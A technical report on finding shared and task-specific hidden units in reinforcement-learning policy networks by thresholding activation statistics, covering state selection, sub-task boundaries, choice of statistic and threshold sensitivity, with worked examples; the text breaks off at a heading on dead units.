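# Finding shared and task-specific hidden units in neural network policies by thresholding activations

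## Policy networks, hidden units and what it means to share them

A policy network is a neural network that maps an agent's observation (such as joint angles or the position of an object) to an action or a distribution over actions. Its hidden units lie between the input and output, and each produces one number for each input. A network that has learned several tasks may use some of these units in all of them and others in only one. The simplest way to tell them apart is to record every unit while the network performs each task, call a unit active in a task if some statistic of its output passes a threshold, and compare the lists of active units across tasks. This procedure seems to have no founding paper or standard protocol. Researchers in reinforcement learning, network pruning and neuroscience have worked out parts of it, usually for other purposes.

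### Inside a small policy network

In deep reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights by trial and error so that the network's actions earn more reward. The usual architecture, according to *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), is the multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. *Deep reinforcement learning for feedback control in a collective flashing ratchet* (2020) uses a small one to switch a physical potential on or off. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each, so there are only 128 hidden units to list individually. A softmax function turns its two outputs into probabilities for "on" and "off".

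Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With three inputs:

*h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*)

The function max(0, *z*) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero.

In an invented example, a hidden unit in the policy for a robot arm that has to pick up a block takes three inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They are the distance from gripper to block, the opening of the gripper and the height of the block. Their weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the bias is −0.3. When the gripper is far away, the observation might be (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). The sum is then 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.85, so the unit is on and outputs 0.85. If only the distance changes and the gripper is now close, the observation might be (0.1,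 0.5, 0.1). The sum is then 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.55, so the unit outputs zero.

ReLU networks suit this kind of analysis because an inactive unit outputs exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights are. Tanh, a common alternative, has no comparable off state, so networks that use it need another definition of "on".

A unit's activation frequency in a task is the share of recorded states on which its output is above zero. Suppose the unit above is on in 700 of 1,000 states while the arm reaches and in 20 of 1,000 while it grasps. Its frequencies are 0.70 and 0.02, and whether 0.02 counts as active depends on the threshold. Applying the threshold gives each task an activation mask, a list of zeros and ones marking which units count as active. A shared unit is active in every task compared, a partly shared unit in more than one but not all, and a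 task-specific unit in exactly one. A dead unit outputs zero or another constant value on all recorded states.

A hidden unit is "shared" here if more than one task uses it. This is narrower than hard parameter sharing, which *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Crawshaw, 2020) describes as several tasks training the same weights. Any single network that serves several tasks shares its weights in that sense, so sharing weights doesn't show which units matter for which tasks. Designers can also impose a division before training, as in one architecture in Crawshaw's survey that gives each task a fixed random binary mask over a layer's features. The method in this report instead derives its masks from the activations of a network trained without any imposed masks.

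### Three ways to have several tasks

A network that handles "several tasks" may receive a task label, be trained on the tasks in turn, or perform one long task with distinct parts. "Shared" means something different in each case, so people who compare results across the three are often comparing different things.

Start with labelled tasks. The weights are fixed, the network has learned all the tasks together, and part of its input says which one to perform. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, studied a simulated underwater vehicle that must find a crab, a shell or an octopus. (Their network outputs an estimated value for each action, strictly speaking, and the agent picks the highest.) The label is a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single one in the place of the current target. A unit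 in the first hidden layer therefore computes

*h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *u*ₖ + *b*)

where *w* · *x* is the weighted sum of the ordinary inputs and *u*ₖ is the weight from label *k* to this unit. The label works as a second bias that changes with the task. If the gripper unit above had a label weight of −1.2 for some task, its sum of 0.85 would become −0.35, and the same observation would leave it off.

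When the network receives a task label, a shared unit is active under every label and a task-specific unit is active under only one. A unit may be task-specific because the label input turns it on, or because the tasks lead the agent into different states. Liu and colleagues divided weights instead of units and found that only about 1.5% of the weights they kept were specific to one task. Around 85% of those were on connections from the label inputs, which is roughly what one would expect from the formula when the tasks are closely related.

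Training on tasks in turn is different because the weights change from task to task. Crawshaw excludes it from multi-task learning, reserving the term for learning a fixed set of tasks simultaneously. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to wiggle (turn on the spot), then to bob (hop), and repeated the cycle, carrying the weights over at each switch. The robot's policy had two hidden layers of 150 units. The researchers grouped units whose activations rise and fall together and examined which groups persisted when the behaviour changed.

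A "shared" unit in that study is one whose relations to other units persist across successive versions of the network. Such a unit may be off in some tasks, and a unit that is on in every task might still have changed its role. One could also record only the final network on all the old tasks, but it may no longer be able to do them, and its mask for a forgotten task would describe a failing policy. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four kinds of parking one after another. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, lost earlier skills after switching to a new kind. Agents trained with SAC, which replays stored experience, kept them for as long as enough old samples stayed in storage.

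In the remaining situation, the tasks compared are sub-tasks of one long task, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, and each sub-task has its own goal. The weights are fixed and no label identifies the current sub-task, so only the state of the world and the analyst's decision about where one ends distinguish reaching from grasping. *Sequential Dexterity* (2023) offers a workable criterion for grasping, which is whether the target object has been lifted. In the household tasks of *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), the next sub-task begins as soon as the current one succeeds.

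Both of those systems, however, use a separate policy for each sub-task, so the question of shared units does not arise in this form. Unit 12 of a picking network does not correspond to unit 12 of an independently trained placing network. The question requires one network that runs through the whole sequence. *Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments* (2025) describes such a policy, built from modules whose weighting changes with the situation. To move an object onto a higher platform, it performs reaching, lifting, reorienting and translating; for a lower platform, dropping replaces lifting. In a network like this, a shared unit would be active in every phase and a task-specific unit in only one. However, a unit that responds to fingertip pressure will look like a "grasping unit" when it may only be detecting touch.

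A policy network may have no task-specific units. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analysed a ReLU network trained on items that appear in several contexts. Every unit in the network was active in more than one context, a pattern neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

### Why anyone wants the division

One reason to look for shared units is curiosity about whether a network reuses what it learns. A network that can find both a crab and a shell might use the same units to navigate in both tasks, or it might have learned to navigate twice, in two sets of units. We can't tell which from its success rate. Liu and colleagues list this as an open question for networks with task labels.

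A more practical reason to study shared units is catastrophic forgetting, in which further training destroys an earlier skill. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has quantified how forgetting depends on task similarity in reinforcement learning. ReLU units give some reason to think overlap matters. If a unit outputs zero on every state of the new task, the gradient (which determines how training changes each weight) is zero for its incoming and outgoing weights, so plain gradient descent on that task leaves them unchanged. The weights of shared units can still change. This argument is only approximate, because training also changes earlier layers, which can push a silent unit above zero, and many training recipes shrink all weights slightly at each step. Still, it suggests that a mask could predict where forgetting will do damage. Lan, Zhang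 and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They score units by how well their activation tracks success on a task, then weaken later updates to the highest-scoring units.

A short list of candidate units is also easier to watch than a whole network, if the list is correct. Liu and colleagues want to find failure modes before an underwater vehicle goes on a long mission. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest watching the stable group of units during further training, so that an engineer notices when it starts to change.

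### A borrowed idea

Researchers were looking for the functions of individual parts of the brain long before neural networks existed. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient nicknamed "Tan", after the one sound he could utter. He found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that the damaged region served speech, as *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates’ parietal lobe* recounts. Recordings from intact brains provide evidence too, showing that some neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys respond selectively to images of objects. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) points out that others respond broadly or to nothing in particular.

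Different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, so there may be no brain region that is both necessary and sufficient for a function. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason researchers lost hope that lesions and recordings would complement each other, with lesions showing which regions a function needs and recordings showing which regions suffice for it.

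The same dispute arose over artificial networks. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews experiments on image classifiers that found little relation between how selective a unit was for one class of image and how much accuracy fell without it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued in response that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Removing a unit selective for beds barely changed overall accuracy but badly damaged recognition of bed-related classes. This argument applies directly to policies, where an average over all tasks could hide the loss of one.

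### Active, informative, necessary

Three claims about a unit and a task are easy to run together:

1. The unit is active in the task: its output is above zero on enough of the recorded states.
2. The unit is informative about the task: its output predicts something about it, such as which task is under way or whether the attempt will succeed.
3. The unit is necessary for the task: performance falls when someone removes the unit's contribution (ablation).

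An activation mask shows only which units are active during a task, not whether the policy depends on them or what information they carry. A unit can be on in every state and still have outgoing weights close to zero, in which case removing it barely changes the policy's output. If its activation is also constant, it carries no information. A unit can also carry information when it is off. If it is off throughout reaching and on throughout grasping, an observer can tell from its activation which of the two is happening.

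A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every state the agent visits in a task cannot be necessary for that task, because setting it to zero changes nothing. This is the best argument for using masks. It weakens once the threshold also counts units that fire occasionally as inactive, because a unit that fires in 2% of states may fire exactly when the gripper has to close.

The difference between informative and necessary units is harder to see, and the literature on policies is not always careful about it. Lan and colleagues show a unit whose activation reliably predicts success at opening a drawer, and they conclude that it encodes a skill critical to the task. The prediction alone does not support this conclusion, because a unit that merely responded to the sight of an open drawer would predict success just as well.

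*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) shows how wide the gap can be between how well neurons' activity predicts a choice and how much the choice depends on those neurons. The team recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged the direction of a moving pattern. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) predicted the monkeys' choices with an average score of 0.70 per neuron, compared with 0.54 in the middle temporal area (MT). The team then silenced each area with a drug. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, a change the team could not distinguish from noise.

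In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on a larger stretch of LIP and tracked the animals trial by trial. Decisions were biased at first, but the bias faded over a few hundred trials while the neurons stayed silent, presumably because other areas compensated. So if removing a part does no harm, that is weak evidence that the part had no role.

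A policy network with frozen weights cannot relearn in this way, but it can have redundant units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a language model in which ablating a single readable unit hardly changed the predictions, because training had spread the same feature over many units. A unit that can be removed with little effect may therefore be irrelevant, or other units may carry the same feature. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models trained to count, altering activations at certain positions in the middle layers flipped the answer, even though little information about the count could be decoded there.

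A part can be necessary for only one task without being specialised for that task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip of an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time, checking after each removal whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped exactly one game, so by the usual logic of lesion studies they would count as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading". The chip's design is fully known, and those transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that only one of the games needed while starting up.

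## Choosing the states on which activations are recorded

To build activation masks, an analyst first runs the trained policy and records the current task or sub-task and the output of every hidden unit at each time step. In the closest precedent, *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017) trained a single agent on six Atari games and ran it for ten episodes (complete runs) of each. For each game, they then computed the share of time steps on which each unit in one layer fired.

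Storing other data alongside the activations is useful. The method in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* also tracks the robot's movements, such as its velocity and turning rate. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, trained one network to control a simulated rodent in four tasks and logged its sensory inputs too, for 25 trials per task. The inputs are the most useful addition because, in a network without memory, they fully determine the activations, so one can pass them through the network again later with a different task label. The activations of a recurrent network like the rodent's also depend on earlier steps, so one has to replay the whole sequence.

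Even when each episode is a separate task, the agent may not know from the start which task it has, so the episode's label may not fit every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (2019) describes an agent that has to collect either red or green items and can tell which only after finding an indicator object. In one episode, it first saw the object at step 21, and its hidden state changed sharply. The steps before that belong to a general search, and labelling them "red" or "green" would make the two tasks look more alike than they are.

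### Where one sub-task ends

Someone has to decide where each part of a long task ends, and sometimes the designers have already done so in the reward. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021) trains a simulated arm to stack objects with a reward in five stages, from reaching and grasping to moving the gripper away from the finished stack. The reward at each step is the value of the highest stage whose value currently exceeds 0.1, plus a fixed amount for every stage below it, so the stage can be read from the total. *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020) rewards reaching, grasping and lifting, and counts a grasp once both fingers touch the object.

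Physical events are an alternative when the reward has no stages. *PointPilot* (2026) uses the width of the gripper to find them in real-robot recordings. A change in width is a candidate event if it is fast enough and lasts long enough. The candidate counts only if it fits the gripper's current state, changes the width enough and ends with the gripper settled in the opposite state. The boundary is the end of a closing movement or the start of an opening one. This method doesn't suit tasks such as opening a drawer well, so for those *PointPilot* also uses contact and the movement of parts in its simulated data.

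People can also mark the boundaries by hand, but they often disagree. When several annotators marked the same actions in video for *Trespassing the Boundaries* (2017), the time that both annotators in a pair had marked averaged 63% of the time that either had marked. With an explicit rule for where an action starts and ends, this rose to 83%. *ENIGMA-360* (2026) reports about 10% inconsistency in temporal boundaries, mostly from trailing movements, such as a hand slowly drawing back after tightening a screw.

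A written rule for placing boundaries matters more than careful judgment. *ManiUnit* (2026) has a rule for supporting movements, which counts a push that prepares for a pickup as part of the pickup. It also adjusts the hand-marked boundaries to keep the gripper events, and people then review every episode. In *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), an automatic pipeline proposes and checks the boundaries, and people review only the cases it fails to resolve.

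Splitting every episode at the same fraction of its length is the one method to avoid, because that fraction can fall at different stages of the task in different episodes. *SARM* (2025) points out that labels based on elapsed time can give the same state, a fully flattened shirt, progress values from 0.2 to 0.8.

### What mislabelled steps do to the masks

Suppose that a share ε of the steps labelled "reaching" are really grasping. A unit's measured activation frequency in reaching is then

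(1 − ε) × (its frequency in reaching) + ε × (its frequency in grasping)

Suppose 3% of the steps labelled as reaching are actually grasping. A unit that is never on in reaching and always on in grasping will then appear to be on in 3% of reaching steps. If the threshold is 1%, this task-specific unit will be counted as shared. Mislabelling usually makes the masks for the two tasks look more similar in this way, and the effect is worse at low thresholds.

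Misplacing the boundary between sub-tasks affects short sub-tasks most. Suppose reaching takes 80 steps and grasping takes 20. If the boundary is five steps early, a fifth of the 25 steps labelled "grasping" are really reaching. If it is five steps late, only about 6% of the steps labelled "reaching" are wrong, but the steps labelled "grasping" leave out the first quarter of the grasp. A unit that fires only in that quarter, as the fingers touch the object, would appear specific to reaching.

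One remedy is to leave out the steps around each boundary. *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?* (2017) did this when scoring how well people and programs locate actions. It dropped a third of the action's length on either side of its start and end, which left only the middle third of each action. For a policy, this would remove the moments of contact, and some units may be active only then. Labeling the steps around contact separately seems better, because units that fire there can then be identified as transition units.

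It is also easy to move the boundaries and see whether the masks change. *Spatially Prompted Visual Trajectory Prediction for Egocentric Manipulation* (2026) compared methods for predicting picking and placing movements under two definitions of the boundary, one of which kept only about half a second on either side of each contact. The same methods performed best under both definitions.

### Visited states or reference states

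The analyst also has to choose which observations to use for each task. The obvious choice is the states the agent visits while doing the task. These are the inputs the network actually receives, but the resulting masks then depend on where the agent goes as well as on how the network processes its inputs. Using one fixed set of reference states for every task removes the differences in where the agent goes, but some of those states may never occur in a given task.

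Suppose a robot arm has two tasks, reaching for a block and placing a block it already holds. A label tells the network which task to do. Let *g* be 1 when the gripper holds the block and 0 otherwise. Unit A ignores the label and computes max(0, 2*g* − 1), so it is on exactly when the gripper holds the block. Unit B computes the same function, except that the reach label subtracts 1.5 from 2*g* − 1, so under that label the unit is off whether or not the gripper holds the block.

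The analyst records 1,000 visited states per task. In reaching, the gripper is always empty. In placing, it holds the block in 900 states and has let go in the last 100. For the reference set, the analyst takes a representative 500 states from each task, so the gripper holds the block in 450 of the 1,000. The analyst then passes the whole set through the network under each label.

| Activation frequency | Reaching, visited states | Placing, visited states | Reach label, reference states | Place label, reference states |
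|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |

On visited states, both units look specific to placing. Activations on the reference states show that only B depends on the task. A detects whether an object is in the hand under both labels, and it seemed specific to placing only because the arm never reaches with a block in its gripper.

Both recordings are valid, but for different questions. The visited states are enough to show which units the arm uses when it reaches. Neither unit is ever on in those states, so removing either would change nothing. Finding out whether training has set a unit aside for placing requires the reference states, which show that it has not done so for A.

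The same table shows a weakness of the reference set. Under the reach label, 450 of its states have the gripper already holding the block. The network never met this combination in training, so its activations there may not be meaningful. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) measures how unfamiliar a state is by the distance from the gripper to its nearest position in the training demonstrations of the same sub-task. When another program had moved the arm before calling a trained policy, this distance averaged 80.1 mm, compared with 25.5 mm at the first handoffs in the paper's proposed system. An analyst could drop reference states where the distance is too large. But the measure covers only the gripper's position, so it would miss the problem with the 450 states, which is that the gripper already holds the block.

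Research on comparing whole networks also suggests that the choice of states matters. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that inputs from different distributions significantly changed the scores of two common similarity measures. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) finds that similarity among inputs carries over into the hidden layers, especially the early ones. Masks are a cruder measure, but the same effect should affect them too. If two tasks involve similar states, their first-layer masks will tend to be similar, whatever the later layers do.

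Reference states cannot distinguish tasks in the common case where the network has fixed weights, no task label as input and no memory. Its activations on a given observation are then the same for every task, so all the masks are identical and every active unit counts as shared. Something other than the observation has to differ, such as the weights. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, for example, compared successive versions of a robot's policy on one pooled set of states. *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition* (Makino, 2022) examined networks trained on separate sub-tasks and mapped their hidden units over a grid of positions and actions. A grid gives rarely visited corners the same weight as frequently visited ones, but it is practical only with a few inputs, since ten bins for each of 20 inputs would make 10²⁰ cells.

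For the phases of one long task, the analyst can only record activations on the states visited in each phase, because the phases consist of different states. The analyst can still reduce the differences between these states by comparing similar moments. Merel and colleagues gave their rodent no cue about its task, so they sorted its movements into behaviours such as running and spinning and compared the network's activity during behaviours that occurred in more than one task.

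### Changing only the task input

When the network receives a task label, the analyst can hold an observation fixed, change the label and see which units respond. This is easiest if every task uses the same input layout. The robot-arm tasks in *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) all share the same state vector structure, and the ordinary ReLU networks used for comparison receive the task's identity as extra inputs attached to the state vector.

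In the first hidden layer, the label acts as a second bias *u*ₖ, so changing the label from 1 to 2 shifts a unit's sum by *u*₂ − *u*₁ on every observation. Whether this turns the unit on or off depends on how close the sum already was to zero for that observation. In later layers, the shift generally varies with the observation, so one has to run the network to find it.

The swap separates the effect of the label from the effect of the states. Write *F*(label, states) for a unit's activation frequency. The difference between placing and reaching on visited states is then the sum of two parts:

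- the effect of the label on placing states: *F*(place, placing states) − *F*(reach, placing states)
- the effect of the states under the reach label: *F*(reach, placing states) − *F*(reach, reaching states)

The label contributes 0 and the states contribute 0.90 for unit A, while the reverse holds for unit B. Swapping the label on reaching states instead has no effect on B, because the gripper is empty in those states and B is off whatever the label. It is therefore safer to swap the label on states from both tasks.

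Researchers have applied the same idea to large robot policies that take written instructions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) drew 10,000 steps from 378 recorded episodes and changed only the instruction, keeping the camera images and the robot's joint state fixed. In one of their two models, reversing words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest estimated effects on the predicted action but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. A mask that stays nearly the same when the label changes is therefore weak evidence that the label has little effect on the policy's actions.

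In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired the same image with different instructions and subtracted the activations. This cancels whatever depends on the image alone, if the effects of image and instruction simply add. They then strengthened what remained in a policy that had mostly ignored its instructions, and its success rate on a set of picking tasks rose from 3.8% to 53.0%, so the isolated part could evidently steer that policy's behaviour.

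However, a policy can sometimes get the task from the scene instead of the label. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave several robot policies an empty instruction in an unchanged scene. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 96.0% of attempts on tasks that differ in the object to pick up, but in only 12.0% on tasks that differ in the goal. With the proper instruction, it succeeded in about 99% on both. They conclude that language matters little to most of these policies when the scene already reveals the goal, yet they could still read the instruction from the policies' activations. So in such scenes, swapping the label may switch some units on or off with little effect on what the robot does, while any units that get the task from the image stay unchanged and look shared.

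### Counting episodes instead of steps

Ten episodes of 100 steps make 1,000 recorded states but nowhere near 1,000 independent observations. *How Do You Act?* (2020) followed a network's activity as it swung up a pole and balanced it, and notes that successive states grow more and more alike once the pole is upright. If each episode has *m* steps and any two steps from the same episode have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* steps tell us about as much about an average as

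*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *n* = 1,000, *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.5, that is about 20.

This matters most for units that fire rarely. A frequency of 0.02 may mean that a unit fires on two steps in every episode, or on 20 steps in a row in the one episode where the block slipped. It is better to compute the frequency within each episode, look at how it varies across episodes, and resample whole episodes to get error bars. Another option is to use a single step from each episode. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) measures how much a unit varies across trials at the last step of the stimulus, so each trial contributes one value. This avoids treating steps from the same trial as independent, but it misses units that are active only at other steps.

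Tasks should also contribute equal numbers of states. If placing takes three times as long as reaching and the analyst pools all the states, three quarters of the reference set will come from placing. Unequal numbers also distort any count of units that fire at least once. Even if the states are independent, a unit that fires in 0.2% of them has a 45% chance of firing at least once in 300 states and an 86% chance in 1,000, so the longer task would appear to use more units.

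Failed episodes need separate treatment. When an arm drops the block and gropes for it on the table, those states may still be labelled as placing, although the arm is not placing anything. Marking sub-task boundaries doesn't solve this. Reviewers in *Grana* (2026) accepted 96% of the annotations that marked only boundaries, but such annotations don't describe what goes wrong inside an unfinished sub-task. Scoring each stage separately helps, because an episode that fails at the grasp can still supply good reaching states. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* (2026) scores reaching, stable grasping and the complete task in this way. The failed parts are worth keeping in a separate group, because units that respond to a slip or a missed grasp may hardly fire anywhere else.

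All of this describes one trained network. A network trained from different random starting weights may have a different mix of shared and task-specific units, and recording more episodes from the first network cannot reveal that. Makino computed his statistics over six trained agents, and Merel and colleagues plotted results for individual training runs. Unit 12 of one network has no counterpart in the next, so one compares the proportion of shared and task-specific units in each layer across runs.

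## Setting the threshold that makes a unit count as active

The recordings contain thousands of outputs for every unit in every task. To reduce these to the single yes or no in an activation mask, the analyst chooses a statistic that summarises the outputs and a cutoff on that statistic. Both choices affect which units count as shared. The statistic deserves more thought than it usually gets, because some common ones depend on a property of the weights that has no effect on the policy's behaviour.

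### Candidate statistics

Suppose the analyst has recorded *N* states in a task, and *h*ₙ is a unit's output on state *n*. There are five obvious ways to summarise those outputs:

- Activation frequency is the share of states on which the unit is on: *f* = (number of states with *h*ₙ > 0) / *N*.
- Mean activation is the average output: *m* = (1/*N*) Σ *h*ₙ.
- The dormant-neuron score divides the unit's mean by the average for its layer: *s* = *m* / *M*, where *M* is the average of *m* over all units in the layer. If outputs can be negative, both averages use absolute values.
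- Variance measures how much the output changes from state to state: *v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ₙ − *m*)².
- Membership of the top *k* per cent ranks the units in a layer by one of these numbers and counts the highest *k* per cent as active.

Whether a unit counts as active can depend on whether the threshold applies to the mean, frequency or variance of its activation. A unit that outputs 0.1 on every state has a mean of 0.1, a frequency of 1 and a variance of zero. Another unit that outputs 2 on 5% of states and zero on the rest also has a mean of 0.1, but its frequency is 0.05 and its variance is 0.19. A cutoff on the mean classifies both units the same way, even though only the second unit's output varies between states.

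The problem with ranking is that it fixes the number of active units in advance. In a layer of 64 units with *k* = 25, every task gets exactly 16 active units, so the masks can't show whether placing uses more units than reaching. A unit can also drop out of a mask because another became more active, even if its own activation stays the same.

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dormant-neuron score to find units that had stopped contributing during training. The paper's method, ReDo, checks all layers at regular intervals and resets every unit whose score is at or below a threshold τ. A reset gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. With τ = 0, the reset leaves the network's output unchanged, and with a small τ it changes the output only slightly. So the score was designed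 to find units that are safe to replace, not to tell tasks apart.

Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) later used the score in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* to track the percentage of dormant units in agents that learned up to seven grid-world tasks together. They treated this percentage as a correlate of the ability to keep learning and made no causal claim.

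An activation mask requires a separate score for each task. Suppose a unit scores 0.1 in one of seven tasks and zero in the other six. If the tasks contribute equal numbers of states and the layer's average is the same in all of them, the unit's pooled score is about 0.014. With a threshold of 0.02, the unit would count as dormant even though it is active in one task.

### Rescaling a unit

The gripper unit from the start of this report has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.3. It outputs 0.85 on the observation where the gripper is far from the block. Suppose its weight to a unit in the next layer is 0.4. It then contributes 0.34 to that unit's input.

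Now multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10, and divide the outgoing weight by 10. The output becomes 8.5 and the outgoing weight 0.04, so the contribution is still 0.34. On the observation with the gripper close to the block, the sum changes from −0.55 to −5.5, and the output is zero either way. In general, for any positive *c*,

max(0, *cz*) = *c* max(0, *z*)

and dividing all the outgoing weights by *c* cancels the factor exactly. The two networks choose the same actions in every possible state, so no experiment on the agent's behaviour could tell them apart. Some of the statistics differ between them all the same.

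| Statistic | Effect of rescaling the unit by 10 |
|---|---|
| Activation frequency | None |
| Mean activation | 10 times as large |
| Dormant-neuron score | Almost 10 times as large in a wide layer, while the scores of all other units fall |
| Variance | 100 times as large |
| Top *k* per cent | None if the ranking uses frequency; otherwise the unit may enter the mask and push another out |

The dormant-neuron score divides by the whole layer's average, so rescaling one unit changes the scores of the others. Suppose a layer has 64 units whose mean activations average 1. If one typical unit is rescaled by 10, the layer's average rises to 73/64, or about 1.14. Another unit's score then drops from 0.022 to about 0.019, below a threshold of 0.02, although neither that unit nor the policy has changed.

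Reward depends only on the policy's actions, so it doesn't push a hidden unit's outputs toward any particular scale. Many training methods also penalise large weights, which favours some scales but doesn't make the outputs of different units comparable.

Some measures based on output size avoid this problem. *Network Layer Analysis for a RL-Based Robotic Reaching Task* (Feldotto, Lengenfelder and colleagues, 2022) divides each unit's output by the highest value it reaches in any episode. Rescaling a unit multiplies its output and its maximum by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. One unusually high output can make all the others look small, so a high percentile would be a safer divisor than the maximum. The analyst can also divide a unit's mean output in grasping by its mean output in reaching, which cancels the factor. Rescaling also leaves a mean of exactly zero unchanged, so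 it doesn't affect which units the dormant-neuron score counts as dormant at τ = 0.

Layer normalization complicates the argument. It gives a layer's sums a standard average and spread on each input, so enlarging one unit's incoming weights also changes its neighbours' normalized sums. But each unit usually has its own learned gain and offset after this step. If the ReLU comes next, multiplying both by 10 and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 10 again leaves the policy unchanged.

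Frequency works only if an inactive unit outputs zero. A leaky ReLU outputs a small negative number where a ReLU outputs zero, so a unit below zero still influences the next layer. Tanh outputs range from −1 to 1, and −0.9 is as strong a signal as 0.9. Variance is a better choice than frequency for tanh units, because their fixed range rules out the rescaling above and a unit stuck at 1 correctly gets a variance of zero.

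### Eight units, several thresholds

Activation frequency is therefore the most sensible default for ReLU policies. A unit counts as active in a task if its frequency is above a threshold, and the labels can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. The table shows invented frequencies for eight units in reaching, grasping and placing, with the resulting labels at three thresholds.

| Unit | Reach | Grasp | Place | Label at 0.1 | Label at 0.2 | Label at 0.5 |
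|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | shared | shared | shared |
| u2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | shared | shared | shared |
| u3 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.08 | reach only | reach only | reach only |
| u4 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.06 | grasp only | grasp only | grasp only |
| u5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.65 | place only | place only | place only |
| u6 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.72 | shared | reach and place | reach and place |
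| u7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead | dead | dead |
| u8 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.25 | shared | reach and place | active in none |

At a threshold of 0.2, the shared units are u1 and u2. At 0.1, they are u1, u2, u6 and u8. Halving the threshold doubles the number of shared units, so someone who reported only one of these results could say that the policy shares a quarter of its units or half of them. At 0.01, every unit except u7 would be shared.

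A unit is shared exactly when its lowest frequency is above the threshold. The lowest frequencies of u1 and u2 are 0.90 and 0.55, and the next highest is 0.15, for u6. Any threshold from 0.15 up to but not including 0.55 therefore gives the same two shared units, which supports using 0.2.

The same check works for individual labels. Unit u3 is specific to reaching at any threshold from 0.08 to 0.80, so its label hardly depends on the analyst's choice. Unit u8 counts as active in both reaching and placing only at thresholds between 0.12 and 0.25. At 0.28, it would count as specific to reaching, though its frequency is only slightly higher in reaching (0.30) than in placing (0.25). It seems better to report the range of thresholds over which each label holds than the label alone, and a unit like u8 might be best left unlabeled.

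Sampling error makes the borderline cases worse. Suppose the recordings are the ten episodes from the earlier example, which were worth only about 20 independent observations. The standard error of a frequency of 0.15 is then

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.08

so the recordings can't tell us whether u6's true frequency in grasping is above 0.2 or below 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 320 independent observations, or roughly 160 such episodes. The label of u4 is safe even with ten.

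Mislabelled steps put a lower limit on the threshold, because they cause some of a unit's activity to be counted under the wrong task. This alone might explain the low frequencies of u3, u4 and u5 outside their main tasks.

A high threshold excludes units that fire only as the fingers close on the block, unless the steps around contact have their own label.

### Units that a frequency cutoff misreads

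#### Dead units

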